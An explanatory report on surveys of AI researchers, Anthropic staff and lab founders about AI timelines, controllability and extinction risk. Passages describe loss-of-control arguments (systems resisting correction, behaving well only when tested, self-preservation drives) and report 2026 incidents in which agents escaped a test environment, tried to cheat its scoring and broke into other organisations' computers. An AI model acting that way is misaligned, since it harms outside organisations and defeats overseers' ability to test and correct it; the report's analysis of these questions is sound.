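When AI Impacts asked in its latest survey which developments over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, 83% of respondents chose AI that makes false information easier to spread, 77% chose the manipulation of public opinion, and 46% chose powerful AI with badly set goals. A separate survey let more than 4,000 researchers write in their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. Portfolio, which cites both results, points out that they are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry mostly about something else.

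Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should be developed. In a December 2024 survey, 34% of respondents said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% said a slower one and 29% said the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have shifted, but slowing the most advanced systems is also a narrower proposal than slowing AI as a whole.

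*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in a Delphi study, a survey in which participants can revise their answers after seeing the group's. They thought 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. With practical precautions, the number fell to five. The threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low, since it included any loss of more than $100 billion, and a single very destructive hurricane can cost that much. Still, these experts seem to regard most of the dangers as manageable. The development of dangerous capabilities was one of the five risks that stayed above 10%.

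### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to identify the beliefs behind people's P(doom), slang for their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, along with about a hundred doctoral students, some twenty of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded his study. About 10% (111 people) replied. Two-thirds of them were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

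Field used a language model to extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI researchers, then turned the nine most common into statements that respondents could agree or disagree with. He defined general AI as a system better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. His main result is based on five of the nine statements.

| Statement, shortened | Field's grouping | Agreed |
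|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Controllable tool | 37% |
| People overstate the catastrophic risks | Controllable tool | 43% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Controllable tool | 35% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | Uncontrollable agent | 51% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Uncontrollable agent | 77% |

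Field's abstract gives the last figure as 78%. Respondents who agreed with one of the "tool" statements tended to agree with the other two, and also to want general AI sooner. Those who agreed with one of the two "agent" statements likewise tended to agree with the other. Field concludes that experts fall into two clusters with different pictures of what AI is.

He found the clusters by looking at correlations between pairs of answers, and did not run a statistical test for whether the respondents form two groups. Correlations can't establish that, because respondents spread evenly along a line from relaxed to worried would produce the same pattern. Height and weight are correlated, for example, but that doesn't mean people divide into a tall, heavy type and a short, light type.

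The clusters also overlap. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate those risks, at least 20% held both views, one from each cluster. They may think the danger is real but smaller than newspapers suggest. Field's clusters are therefore more useful for describing two lines of thought than for counting the people who hold each one.

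The survey's most quotable result, the 77%, is weak evidence about control, because a researcher might want colleagues to think about catastrophe only out of concern that criminals could misuse an obedient system. The statement about turning AIs off is more informative. Only 35% agreed that people can always do it, even though most of the researchers surveyed don't specialise in safety.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

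Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims. This is the idea behind Russell's argument. For example, a system that manages a warehouse and one that searches for new drugs both fail at their tasks if someone switches them off, and both could do more with extra computing power.

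Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and another 63% had at most heard of it. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the term, which understates how many had. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Field infers that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

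The correlation behind this inference is weak, at −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

The few safety researchers in the sample could account for most of even that correlation. Their average ratings in Field's table are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. They disagreed far more strongly than everyone else with the idea that people overstate the risks. If those seven also knew the term well, as people in their field should, a rough calculation gives a correlation of about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

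Even a strong correlation between familiarity and concern would not show which came first. People who already suspect that AI is dangerous have more reason to read about the danger than people who find the idea silly. Someone who finds the arguments convincing may then work in the field and learn its vocabulary, while an unconvinced reader may forget the terms. In both cases, familiarity and concern would be correlated even if ignorance made no one sceptical.

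People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation, more than twice as many as knew the term for the argument well or fairly well. His data would support the opposite inference about equally well. The more concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could claim that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works.

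Field did run an experiment that bears on whether unfamiliarity causes low concern. Each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three warned about the dangers of technology, including one by Russell and one from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention general AI. If unfamiliarity caused low concern, the warnings should have raised it. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A few minutes' reading also does little to make someone familiar with a field.

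Better evidence against the inference comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else. If unfamiliarity made people less worried, their median should have been lower. Unfamiliarity may well explain why some individuals aren't worried, but there is little sign that it explains the disagreement as a whole.

### Eight weeks of argument

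In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether sceptics would change their minds after weeks of reading and discussion with people who are worried, as they should if they merely lacked information. The test was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts in the field, and eleven concerned participants, all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger, referred the concerned participants.

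Over eight weeks, the 22 participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below a small fraction of its present size, for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

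| Median forecast | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the five-point fall in the concerned group's forecasts. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4. Yet each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap between these participants.

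The institute also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts about 2100. One of the best directly concerned control: whether METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, would find before 2030 that some systems had a set of dangerous abilities, including the ability to avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. Participants estimated how they would revise their forecasts after a yes and after a no. Weighted by the chance of each answer, these revisions would shrink the gap between a typical pair's forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

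The finding is relevant but would matter little, because a system that can resist shutdown in a test would cause a catastrophe only if it also had a reason to resist in earnest and the means to cause one, and if society failed to react. The participants still disagreed mainly about how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

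Moderate differences on four such points can produce a very large gap in the final forecast. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps and each participant multiplies the four probabilities. Someone who gives each step 19% arrives at roughly the sceptics' 0.12%, while someone who gives each step 67% arrives at 20%. A 3.5-fold difference at each step becomes a roughly 170-fold difference in the final forecast.

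In making their estimates, the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, and they were more willing to follow a chain of reasoning to an unprecedented conclusion.

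When the institute extended the period to a thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median rose to 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Many sceptics therefore think AI could go very badly wrong, but expect it to take longer or to stop short of extinction. The project had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't establish how common either view is, though it does show that the two sides may not reach agreement even with a lot of time and good faith.

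### Asking the people who lead AI safety

People who work to prevent an AI catastrophe give much higher estimates of the risk than published researchers do. Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leading figures in AI safety and the study of extinction risks, answered a survey in February 2026, before the meeting. Among the 59 who allowed publication of their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of general AI was 2033.

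The general version of AI Impacts' question has no deadline, which should make its answers higher, yet its median is 10%. The summit's respondents are a selected group, since people who think AI is harmless, or general AI centuries away, are unlikely to become leaders in a field that studies its dangers. Researchers who care mostly about present harms, such as biased hiring software, tend to call their subject AI ethics and would probably not be at such a summit. Attendees who kept their answers private may also differ from those who made theirs public.

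The 25% figure may still be right despite this selection effect, since many of these people have studied the question for years and most conference authors have not. But the survey doesn't show whether studying the subject made them worried or whether they took it up because they were already worried. It is good evidence of what leaders in AI safety believe, but not of what experts in general believe.

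### Why it might be uncontrollable, and why it might not

The case for expecting a loss of control begins with how developers make modern AI. They train a system by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing a goal into it line by line. The score only approximates what they want, so the system may end up pursuing something that led to good scores in training but no longer matches their intentions in new situations. Instrumental convergence then gives it a reason to resist correction, which would interfere with whatever it is pursuing.

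With most technologies, engineers learn from failures. The worry is that this stops working once an AI system understands its situation better than its overseers do, because it may behave well whenever they test it. Developers would then see reassuring results until the system had enough freedom to act differently, and the first serious failure might be irreversible.

Sceptics reply that this account treats what is only a program as an independent agent. One of Field's respondents wrote that intelligence and autonomy are separate, and that current language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Heidy Khlaaf objects instead that predictions of doom are too vague to test, telling Scripps News that "scientific claims require falsifiability".

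The point about motivation is somewhat weaker now that companies sell AI as agents that pursue goals over many steps. A system doesn't need desires of its own to cause trouble if people give it a goal and the means to pursue it. Khlaaf's complaint is fair against a bare claim that everyone will die by 2036, but less fair against the separate steps of the argument, since researchers can test whether systems evade shutdown or behave differently when they detect a test.

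The best argument that AI can be controlled is that intelligence does not automatically bring power. People decide which accounts, machines and money a system can use, and they can grant access a little at a time, keep logs and withdraw permission after a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that society can control even very capable AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what systems may do. If progress is gradual, early failures will be small enough to learn from. The physical world adds further obstacles. Eric Xing, for example, stresses how difficult it is to make a virus.

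People who expect a loss of control answer that the limits will not last, because every limit costs money. A company that makes its agents wait for human approval will be slower than a competitor that doesn't, and once hospitals and banks depend on a system, turning it off becomes very expensive, even if the off switch works. An AI also wouldn't need hands to make a virus. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run, so a cleverer system could trick someone into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book whose title predicts that superhuman AI would kill everyone, suggested that a system might use an automated laboratory instead.

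Larsen and Soares show at most that such a route is conceivable. The biology is still just as hard, so Xing's objection remains a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than loss of control. It is a weaker objection to loss of control, which doesn't require a virus. People could lose control because they have handed over too many decisions to take them back, or because no one notices in time that a system is working towards a different goal. Audits and restricted access can prevent both, but only if companies keep using them even when a competitor doesn't.

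## What do people who work at the frontier laboratories expect?

Anthropic staff expect much faster AI progress than the American public does. No other frontier laboratory appears to have published a comparable poll, so it is unclear whether staff elsewhere agree. There is even less evidence on whether insiders think AI will stay controllable, and most of it comes from people worried enough to speak publicly.

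### Agreement about today, disagreement about 2030

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 16 October, provides the best evidence on the expected pace of AI progress. It compares polls of 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 US adults. NDTV reports that Morning Consult polled the adults between 11 and 23 August and weighted their answers to represent the country, while Anthropic polled its staff between 9 and 12 August. For eight tasks, ranging from routine email to a Nobel-level discovery, both groups said what AI could do now and what it would be able to do later. They also estimated how much of their own work AI could do by 2030.

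The table combines figures from the study with others from TecnoAndroid's account of it.

| | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already run and publish a scientific study | about 25% | about 25% |
| AI will do research on its own by 2027 | about 90% | 38% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of own work AI could do by 2030 | 75% | 28% |
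| AI could do at least 80% of own work by 2030 | over half | 5% |
| A suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% |

The rows on people's own work cover US workers, and the last row covers those who use AI at work.

The two groups have similar views of how capable current AI is at scientific research, but their forecasts for 2027 are about fifty points apart. According to TecnoAndroid, their views of current AI were especially close on complex tasks like this one.

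Some of the disagreement is about whether AI will ever be able to do these tasks. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of US adults said it never would, compared with at most 2% of staff. If the 40% refers to the Nobel-level discovery, presumably the hardest of the eight tasks, then 60% of adults think AI could eventually make one, and about two-thirds of that group (39 of every 60) would expect it by 2030. That is still well below the staff's 91%, but much closer to it than the 39% of all adults.

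The public's answers are also changing. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults about the Nobel-level discovery again in September, 44% expected it by 2030, up from 39% a month earlier. Chance alone would rarely produce a five-point difference between samples this large.

### Do insiders know something the public doesn't?

Insiders have better access to AI. ITHome, citing Business Insider, reports that Anthropic's staff have bigger budgets for AI tools than ordinary workers and often try models before their release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the laboratories, puts one 36-hour research run inside a laboratory at 31 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. That would cost about $1,250 at list prices. A customer using a $200 monthly plan to its limit would use about 3 million tokens in the same time.

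If private access explained the gap, staff should also rate today's AI more highly than the public does. TecnoAndroid makes this argument, and it is a good one against the idea that laboratories are hiding systems far better than anything on sale. People who used such a system every day would surely be more likely than a random adult to say that AI can already carry out a scientific study.

The argument is weaker against a more modest version of the claim, that some employees have tested an unfinished model that can almost run a study unaided. Such an employee would honestly answer "not yet" for today and "yes" for 2027, as most of the staff did. This private knowledge would explain why the two groups agree about the present but differ widely about 2027. The gap for 2030 is just as wide, and private knowledge would explain it much less well, because nobody has tried the models of 2030.

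The agreement about the present could also be partly a coincidence, because the staff could draw on daily work with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, while many of the adults have never used AI and must have been guessing.

The groups also disagree about how much AI helps them now. Staff were more than twice as likely as other AI users to say that it cuts the time for a suitable task, such as summarising a document, by at least three quarters. TecnoAndroid also reports that after coding agents arrived, Anthropic's engineers tripled the lines of code they produced within a month, though more code doesn't necessarily mean better software. Someone who has seen such a jump may expect more of them without knowing any secret about what AI can do today. Access may therefore affect insiders' beliefs about the speed of progress, even though it has little visible effect on their beliefs about what AI can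 do now.

### Regular users and technical workers

If experience with AI makes people expect faster progress, outsiders who use it a lot should resemble Anthropic's staff, and they partly do. Among US adults who have never tried AI tools, 28% think AI will be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030. The figure is 56% among US adults who regularly use AI at work and 96% among Anthropic's staff.

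Technical workers' expectations are closer to the public's than to those of laboratory staff. US workers in computing, engineering and science think AI could do 33% of their work by 2030, compared with 28% for all workers. Those who also use AI regularly say 40%. That is 12 points above the figure for all workers, or about a quarter of the 47-point gap between the public and laboratory staff.

Experience with AI may not explain even that quarter, because people who expect a lot from AI have more reason to use it. But "regular use" covers both someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weekly report and someone who runs several agents all day. Anthropic's staff are probably much closer to the second, so comparing them with people who use AI in similar ways could shrink the gap further.

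An earlier Anthropic survey covered about 9,700 Claude users, a group between the public and the laboratories' staff. Nearly six in ten expected AI to handle a larger share of their work in twelve months, and over a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of their work, according to The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most*. People in jobs where AI can do very little expected about as much improvement as people in jobs that it can largely do, but users who delegated more of their work to Claude expected AI to handle a larger share.

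The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* overstates one result of this survey. By the article's own figures, 33% of users said AI could do 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60% to 90%, and about 4% said all of them. So half of users put the share at 30% or more, which is a much weaker claim than the headline.

### From five answers to 17% growth

Sacher and colleagues derived a forecast of 17.1% economic growth in 2030 from the staff's answers and 5.4% from the public's. The US economy grew by 2.2% last year.

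No employee had to write down 17.1%. The researchers took five answers from each person and put them into a model of the US economy that Anthropic had built earlier:

1. Which tasks AI will be able to do.
2. How much people will use it for those tasks.
3. How much of the work it will do without a human.
4. How much time it will save.
5. How long people who lose their jobs will take to find new ones.

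The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. In a nurse's job, for example, AI might take over charting vital signs and speed up drafting discharge instructions, but it can't bathe patients. The model adds up such changes across the economy. Several high answers from one person can therefore produce very high growth, even if none is extreme.

The typical American expects much less than that. Inc. Russia reports that the median adult expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do.

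Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents three scenarios from the same model. In the one it calls extreme, AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself and growth reaches about 15% a year. The median employee's answers imply even faster growth. Several economists reviewed a draft of the model. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model leaves out robots, government policy and financial crises.

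Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) cites an essay in which two economists outside the company, Ben Moll and Alex Imas, dismiss predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade. They point out that a country growing at 16.6% a year would be ten times richer in 15 years. The staff's figure is slightly higher, but it covers only 2030 and does not indicate how long such growth would last.

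People in the AI industry also give far lower numbers when asked directly about economic growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, superforecasters, the public and AI experts between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts included 27 people from companies that develop or apply frontier models and 25 who work on AI policy. Their median forecast for average growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.5% a year, the same as the economists'. Even if AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median AI expert expected only 3.7%.

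Part of the difference between 2.5% and 17.1% must come from the method. Karger and colleagues showed people the historical growth rates and asked for a number, in a survey that took about eight hours on average. Most people will not write 17% after seeing a chart on which growth rarely goes above 4%. The samples also differ. Karger and colleagues pooled industry staff with policy researchers, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished the survey. They also asked for the average over a five-year period that falls mostly before 2030. Still, 17.1% is better read as the output of one particular model, given the staff's beliefs about AI, than as the growth they would predict if asked.

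Most of the staff expect US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most US workers expect about 8% or less, according to ITHome. The rate is now 4.2%. The model predicts about 5% based on the public's answers and 11.9% in the extreme scenario, so the staff's unemployment forecast is consistent with what they believe about AI.

Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work expect higher unemployment, and that this relationship is about equally strong in both groups. Insiders and outsiders seem to agree roughly on what capable AI would do to jobs, but to disagree about how capable it will be. Karger and colleagues found nearly the opposite among their experts, whose long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Both findings can be right, because Sacher and colleagues compared two groups,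 while Karger and colleagues compared experts with one another.

### One company, asking its own staff

A poll in which 91% of employees foresee Nobel-level discoveries is useful to Anthropic, which sells Claude and whose value depends heavily on what people think AI will soon be able to do. That same autumn, the company also filed an S-1, the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public (thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

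The staff may have been sincere. More than half said AI could do most of their own work within about four years, and most expected very high unemployment, which are predictions a company would be unlikely to advertise. But employees answering their employer's poll may hesitate to express doubts about the product, and people who expect slow progress are less likely to join such a company.

Another 23,075 people chose to fill in the questionnaire on the Anthropic Institute's website. Their answers implied growth of 12.5%, which was closer to the staff's figure than to that of the representative sample of Americans. This hints at how much self-selection can matter.

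Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, who co-wrote the study, gives a reason to take the staff's view seriously anyway. He thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so its experience may show what is coming elsewhere. This is plausible for software firms but much less so for construction and haulage. Workers in trades, production and transport expected AI to take over the smallest share of their jobs.

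Even inside Anthropic, it is hard to say how much work AI does. The median employee thought AI already does 51% of the work needed to build a frontier model, and expected 80% by the end of 2027 and 95% in 2030. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. The two current figures are compatible, because an AI system can do much of the work on a project that a person leads, but someone could cite the 51% to impress an audience or the 26% to reassure one.

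Anthropic staff don't seem to think AI will replace them soon. NDTV reports that 95% expected the company to employ more people within a year. They may expect AI to do most of their current tasks while they move on to others, or just expect a fast-growing company to keep hiring for now.

### The insiders who warn about control

The headline results of the Anthropic study cover capabilities, work and the economy, but not whether staff think people will be able to control general AI. The evidence on that question comes mostly from statements by individuals.

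The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, and the movement of the same name are about how fast the leading companies should develop AI. Amodei partly agrees with the movement. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*, he thinks controls on the frontier laboratories would "modulate" the pace while the rest of the industry caught up. But an open letter is a poor measure of opinion inside a company, because someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, been cautious about their job or never seen the text.

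Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew more attention. He said that the rush to build self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives". According to Coxon, Anthropic worries about safety but races to build superintelligence first because it believes that it is the only responsible laboratory (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). If he is right, concern about safety can speed up development, since a company that distrusts its competitors has a reason to stay ahead of them.

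Others in the industry shared some of his worry. Hours before Coxon's announcement, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast." Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes the post, in which Clark added that he wasn't sure. Paul Christiano backed Coxon's warning from outside Anthropic. Chivers notes that Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016. Evan Hubinger also takes the danger seriously but has stayed at Anthropic, so whether someone resigns is not a reliable sign of how worried they are.

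Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and what motivates them, published filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so probably nobody would control one.

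Nanda's 10% matches the latest median estimate among published researchers, although his figure is a minimum and covers only extinction. Irving's estimate is far higher than most researchers'.

The interviewees also disagree about what to do. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, while Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. Amodei has called for the industry to slow down together, but Irving thinks companies exaggerate how far they depend on one another and could stop on their own.

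Palisade itself says that its interviewees are not representative. SMARTmania reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade had also released only 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed. Nor is it neutral, since it broadly agrees with Coxon, and Ladish, the only person from Anthropic in the series, went on to lead it. The interviews are therefore almost no evidence of whether the 1,334 people in Anthropic's poll share these fears.

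Many people suspect that such warnings are marketing, since saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful, but this explains executives' warnings better than those of people who resign and ask governments to restrain their former employer. Former staff can have other motives, such as a new career in advocacy, but they have no obvious motive to sell Claude. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers that they should distrust what she says because a laboratory pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*.

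In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most capable internal models could be safely released. Parekh, who relays the story, mentions more than two dozen sources and an internal debate over whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones. "Many" could mean fifty people or a majority. Employees may also consider a model too dangerous to release because criminals would misuse it, even if it does exactly what its developers tell it to do.

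By then, staff had seen some failures of control themselves. In 2026, agents at more than one laboratory acted outside the limits their developers had set, including by breaking into other organisations' computers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped an isolated test environment and were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored and how to cheat it. Anthropic also had incidents, and told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration explained them better than misaligned goals did. It later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms that thezvi reproduces. An employee could see such cases as small losses of control, or as ordinary security failures that better isolation would prevent.

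### What nobody has asked

Polling staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind with Anthropic's questions would show whether fast timelines are typical of insiders or specific to Anthropic. Its founders set it up with a focus on the dangers of AI, so its staff may differ from those at other laboratories in how near they think general AI is. If, within a laboratory, employees who test unreleased models expected faster progress than their colleagues in legal or sales, access to those models would look like a better explanation for fast timelines than it does now.

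The lack of a staff poll on control is a bigger gap, though such a poll would not be difficult to run. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that Anthropic commissioned a poll of nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, in which job loss was the dominant fear. There is no published equivalent for Anthropic's own employees. No frontier laboratory has published its staff's answers to AI Impacts' question about extinction and disempowerment either, so there is no insider figure to compare with the published researchers' 10%.

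## How do founders differ from their staff and from one another?

Most founders of frontier laboratories think general AI is near and dangerous, but they predict it will arrive anywhere from 2025 to the 2040s, and they disagree about what to do. In 2026 several came to favor slower development, which many of their employees had already asked governments to make possible. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is the clearest exception.

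### Seven founders' forecasts

The table uses the founders' own dated statements. Both of Musk's dates and Hassabis's first one come from *AI Prediction Scorecard*, a web page that tracks predictions about AI.

| Founder | Forecast | What the forecast covers | Later statement | View on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2024: possibly within "a few thousand days" | Superintelligence, with no definition | January 2025: OpenAI knows how to build general AI | 2015: probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival |
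| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024: possibly 2026, possibly much later | AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | January 2026: possibly in one to two years | November 2026: the right choices can make the risks very small |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2023: in five to ten years | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Early 2026: perhaps within five years | July 2026: capabilities are outpacing researchers' understanding |
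| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2011: 50% by 2028 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2023: still 2028 | 2011: the biggest risk of the century |
| Elon Musk, xAI | April 2024: by the end of 2025 | AI smarter than any single human | November 2024: general AI by 2026 | 2024: a 10% to 20% chance that it goes badly |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | July 2023: possibly this decade | Superintelligence | November 2025: five to twenty years, for AI that learns as well as a person | 2023: nobody knows how to control a superintelligence |
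| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2025: "in sight", no year | AI that surpasses people in every way | No year since | September 2026: liability gives each company reason to prevent harm |

Only Legg attached probabilities to years. He gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. AI Impacts uses the same format, so his forecast is the easiest to compare with the researchers' 2042. Amodei's "possibly 2026" is compatible with a median date in the 2030s, so it is a much weaker claim than it sounds.

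*AI Prediction Scorecard* lists Altman's "few thousand days" as a forecast of general AI, but his essay was about superintelligence. Three thousand days from the essay's publication in September 2024 is late 2032. If superintelligence takes longer than general AI, as most people assume, his date for general AI must be earlier. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) reports that two years after the essay, his co-founder Greg Brockman launched the GPT-6 Astra model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". The phrase is hard to check because an "era" can begin with almost any model.

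Sutskever's later forecast fits the usual picture of founders least well. It runs from about 2030 to 2045, which includes the published researchers' date of 2042. His reason was that current models generalise far worse than people do, and that the field needs new research as well as larger models. That puts him close to the majority in the AAAI survey who doubted that scaling alone would be enough.

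FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* plots changes in the forecasts of people and groups that have published at least two precise dates. Of the seven founders, only Amodei and Hassabis qualify. FutureSearch, which sells AI research and forecasting tools, asks when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, and admits that this stretches some forecasters' definitions. Most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Amodei and several others then moved theirs later during 2025. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

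Judging by his own statements, Amodei's forecast has changed less. In January 2025 he said powerful AI was two to three years away, and in January 2026 he said it could be as little as one to two years away. Both statements point to 2027 or 2028.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. They now disagree about how near general AI is and how controllable it will be, so expertise in deep learning evidently doesn't settle either question.

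Hinton used to think general AI was thirty to fifty years away or more. In spring 2023 he left Google and shortened his estimate to between five and twenty years, without much confidence. One of his reasons was that digital systems can share what they learn. A thousand copies of a model can each train on different documents and then pool the changes to their internal numbers, so that every copy learns from all of them. People have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words. He was also struck that language models hold far more knowledge than any person with far fewer connections than a human brain, which suggested to him that their way of learning might be better than ours.

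He fears losing control of AI because there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. In December 2024 he put the chance of human extinction from AI within thirty years at 10% to 20%. He can't derive that number from this reasoning, because nobody has a set of past cases to count.

Bengio had expected human-level AI to take several decades, perhaps a century. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he shortened his estimate to between a few years and a couple of decades, because machines had mastered language much sooner than he had expected. He worries most that AI agents will try to preserve themselves. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI that only explains and predicts, which he thinks is a safer route to very capable AI than the one companies have chosen.

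LeCun, who led AI research at Meta before founding his own company, thinks language models are the wrong approach. He often says they are less intelligent than a cat, according to the newsletter *AGI Forecasting*. A cat can predict what will happen if it jumps on a shelf, remember where things are and plan a route, because it has a world model, an internal picture of how its surroundings work. Language models learn mainly from text, and LeCun doubts that making them larger will give them a world model. His company is trying to build AI that learns world models.

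LeCun may be right that current AI is less capable than a cat but wrong about its ability to do office work, and LEAP's definition of general AI excludes physical tasks. On control, he argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate and that engineers can build limits into a system's objectives. But the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on such a wish.

### Why build something you are afraid of?

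Few people would start a company to build a technology they think could kill everyone. Founders who have done so usually say that someone will build general AI anyway, that the danger depends on who builds it and how, and that they will be more careful than others.

DeepMind was the first of the labs, founded in 2010 when hardly anyone else was seriously trying to build general AI, so its founders could hope to have time to be careful. Hassabis described the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Legg, his co-founder, was already worried about the risks. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their work.

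Altman started OpenAI partly because Google owned DeepMind. He told Musk in a May 2015 email that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman and Musk launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. Its 2018 charter warns against a race that leaves no time for safety, and promises that OpenAI will stop competing if a careful project with compatible values gets close to general AI first.

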